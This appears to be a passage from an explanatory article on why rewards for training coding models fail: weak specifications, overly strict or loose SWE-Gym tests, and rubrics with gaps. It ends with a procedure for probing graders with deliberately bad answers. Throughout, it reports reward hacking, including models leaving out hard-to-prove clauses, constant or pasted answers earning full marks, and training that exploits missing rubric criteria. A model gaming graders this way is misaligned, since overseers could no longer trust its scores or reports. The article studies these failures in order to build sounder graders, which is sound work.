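The same version reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the reward at a time. It used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 232 programs unlike those in training:

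| Reward used in training | Specifications that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the wrong-output tests | 4.15% | 19.11% |
| Without the verifier | 1.56% | 29.42% |

The figure in the bottom row of the last column is high because that column counts every specification that compiles, whether or not it verifies. A specification can reject wrong outputs just by being too strict. The extreme case is `ensures false`, which rejects every output, right or wrong. The verifier blocks specifications that are too strict, while the tests penalise ones that are too loose. The tests had little effect on how many specifications verified. With eight attempts per program, the difference between 4.42% and 4.15% is five attempts out of 1,856.

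### At least as strong as the reference

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, had met the same problem a year earlier. When they rewarded only compiling and verifying, more specifications verified but their quality fell, because the model left out any clause that was hard to prove. They then added a reward for being at least as strong as a reference specification, which the verifier checks in two parts:

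1. The new specification permits every input that the reference permits.
2. For those inputs, every output that the new specification allows is one that the reference also allows.

This stopped the decline but led to slightly fewer proofs. For the largest model, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share that passed both parts from 4.7% to 7.7% on a hard set of 300 programs.

The two parts cover every possible input, unlike a handful of test outputs. But the result depends on the reference specification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated Yan and colleagues' references, and only the verifier checked them. If a reference is `ensures true`, any specification is at least as strong as it.

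Huang and colleagues give a less extreme example of a method that searches a list for a name. The reference specification requires only that if the method reports a match, there is one, so a method that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a clause about the first item in the list, and its specification rejected five. Because that specification already beat the reference, the model could earn no more reward by improving it. The SpecRL model's specification stated the full rule, that the method reports a match exactly when there is one, and rejected all eight.

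Both methods compare a specification with the existing program or a reference derived from it, and neither uses a written requirement. Suppose the program that should return the largest number in a list has a bug and returns the first element instead. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the recorded output would be 3, and the correct answer, 5, could appear among the "wrong" outputs. The specification with the highest reward would then describe the bug exactly.

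Even strong models write faulty specifications for programs that work. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.1% of the problems in *SWE-Proof*, a benchmark in which models fix real software problems and prove their fixes correct. A later audit rejected 63.6% of the model's specifications overall and 58.1% of those for problems it had resolved.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Most rewards for coding models use ordinary tests instead of proofs, and these tests sometimes accept wrong code and reject correct code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub. The model sees a bug report or request, called an issue, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The reward is 1 if the patch passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if not. Such collections usually accept a task after checking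 its tests against one wrong answer and one right one: the original code must fail and the reference fix must pass.

The researchers had Claude and GPT models compare every condition in the tests with the issue. Whenever a condition looked too strict, a model wrote a different fix that followed the issue, and the researchers ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In one task, the issue called for a warning without specifying the wording, but the test accepted only the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Two used the exact sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording.

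To check whether the tests also accepted wrong patches, the researchers examined 1,854 different patches that an untrained model had written and that had passed the tests. At least 26.1% were wrong, meaning that the researchers could run an example in which the patch broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% remained undecided.

These figures depend partly on the models' judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with 33 of 45 complaints about tests. Of 15 supposedly wrong patches, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other judged 12. The true rates might be somewhat lower, but they are still not low.

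Dropping tasks that the model never solves, which designers often do because they assume the tasks are too hard, leaves in the faulty tasks that affect training. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But a model trained with GRPO learns almost nothing from a task that always scores 0, so removing such tasks has little effect. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, while dropping the never-solved tasks brought no such gain on average.

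### Checklists with gaps

A spreadsheet or a report has no simple test of correctness, so designers often have a language model score it against a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary words, and use the score as the reward. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a Total column to a sales sheet. The rubric checks that the column exists and that the totals are right. One attempt uses formulas. Another pastes in the numbers, so its totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits a sale. Both attempts get full marks because the rubric doesn't check for formulas. This omission is hard to see from the rubric alone but obvious when the two attempts are compared.

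Their tool compares attempts in this way and revises the rubric. They tested it on 259 spreadsheet tasks against a plain rubric that the same model wrote from the task:

| Grader | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym's hidden tests | 26.1% of passing patches are wrong | 55% of tasks reject some reasonable fix |
| Plain spreadsheet rubric | 42.6% of wrong outputs pass | 2.6% of correct outputs fail |
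| RubricCraft's rubric | 29.5% of wrong outputs pass | 0% of correct outputs fail |

The first row can't be compared directly with the others because it reports shares of different things. The comparison between the two rubrics also isn't quite even, since RubricCraft's generator saw how the reference answer differed from the starting spreadsheet. When the tool had only one attempt to look at, the revisions themselves made no difference to the grading. When it used attempts from three different models, an audit of 19 of the resulting revisions found that the reference answer was wrong in 11.

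A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics that omitted important kinds of failure. Strong graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those without it preferred the answers from before training.

### Submitting bad answers on purpose

Most of the faults in this section would have shown up if someone had sent the grader a few chosen answers before training. A reasonable procedure is:

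1. Submit an empty answer and some constant ones, such as 0, 1 and an empty list. They should earn nothing, apart from any partial credit the designer intended. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 147 training environments that looked for large clusters of identical scores, usually a sign that a constant answer earns credit. Those audits took place during training, but a constant answer can be tried on the first day.
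2. Submit answers already known to be wrong, including the original unfixed code.
3. Submit correct answers in an unusual form, with a different algorithm, different wording or a different layout. A low score means the grader demands something the task doesn't mention.
4. Take a correct program, introduce one fault and submit it again.
5. Search the task for its own answer, including functions the program can call, and files or earlier versions of the code that the model can open.
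6. For each written requirement, find the test or clause that would fail if a program ignored that requirement and met all the others.

The last step is the most laborious, but it is the only one that begins with the requirement. Suppose the task is "return the exam scores in ascending order, keep repeated scores, and leave the original list unchanged". The specification requires the result to be in ascending order and to contain the same values as the original. For the scores 85, 70, 70:

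| Requirement | A program that breaks only this one | Does the specification exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns 85, 70, 70 | Yes |
| Keep repeated scores | Returns 70, 85 | No |
| Leave the original unchanged | Returns 70, 70, 85 but also sorts the original | Yes, because a Dafny method may change only what its specification lists |

The second row reveals the fault. The clause should require each value to appear as many times in the result as in the original.

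A failed proof isn't enough to put "yes" in the last column, since the verifier may have rejected the faulty program only because it lacked the loop hints that Dafny needs. Checking the specification directly on the input 85, 70, 70 and the wrong output, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *VeriContest* (2026) combines several of these steps for a benchmark of programming problems. Code that an online judge has accepted must verify, the specification must reject a set of wrong outputs, and at least two experts review each problem.

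Rubrics can go through the same steps. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors of known types into medical answers. A grader often caught several of these types once the rubric mentioned them. To check for invented studies, however, it relied on its own memory of which studies exist, so even a clear criterion can require knowledge the grader lacks.

These checks take little compute compared with training. Testing five submissions for each of Tan's 883 problems would take about 4,400 verifier runs, compared with about 200,000 in the first training run. Writing the submissions takes more work. Language models can do much of it, but they may overlook the same things as the model being trained. Some of RubricCraft's revisions made a rubric worse, for instance by making it accept a mistake that all three models had made.
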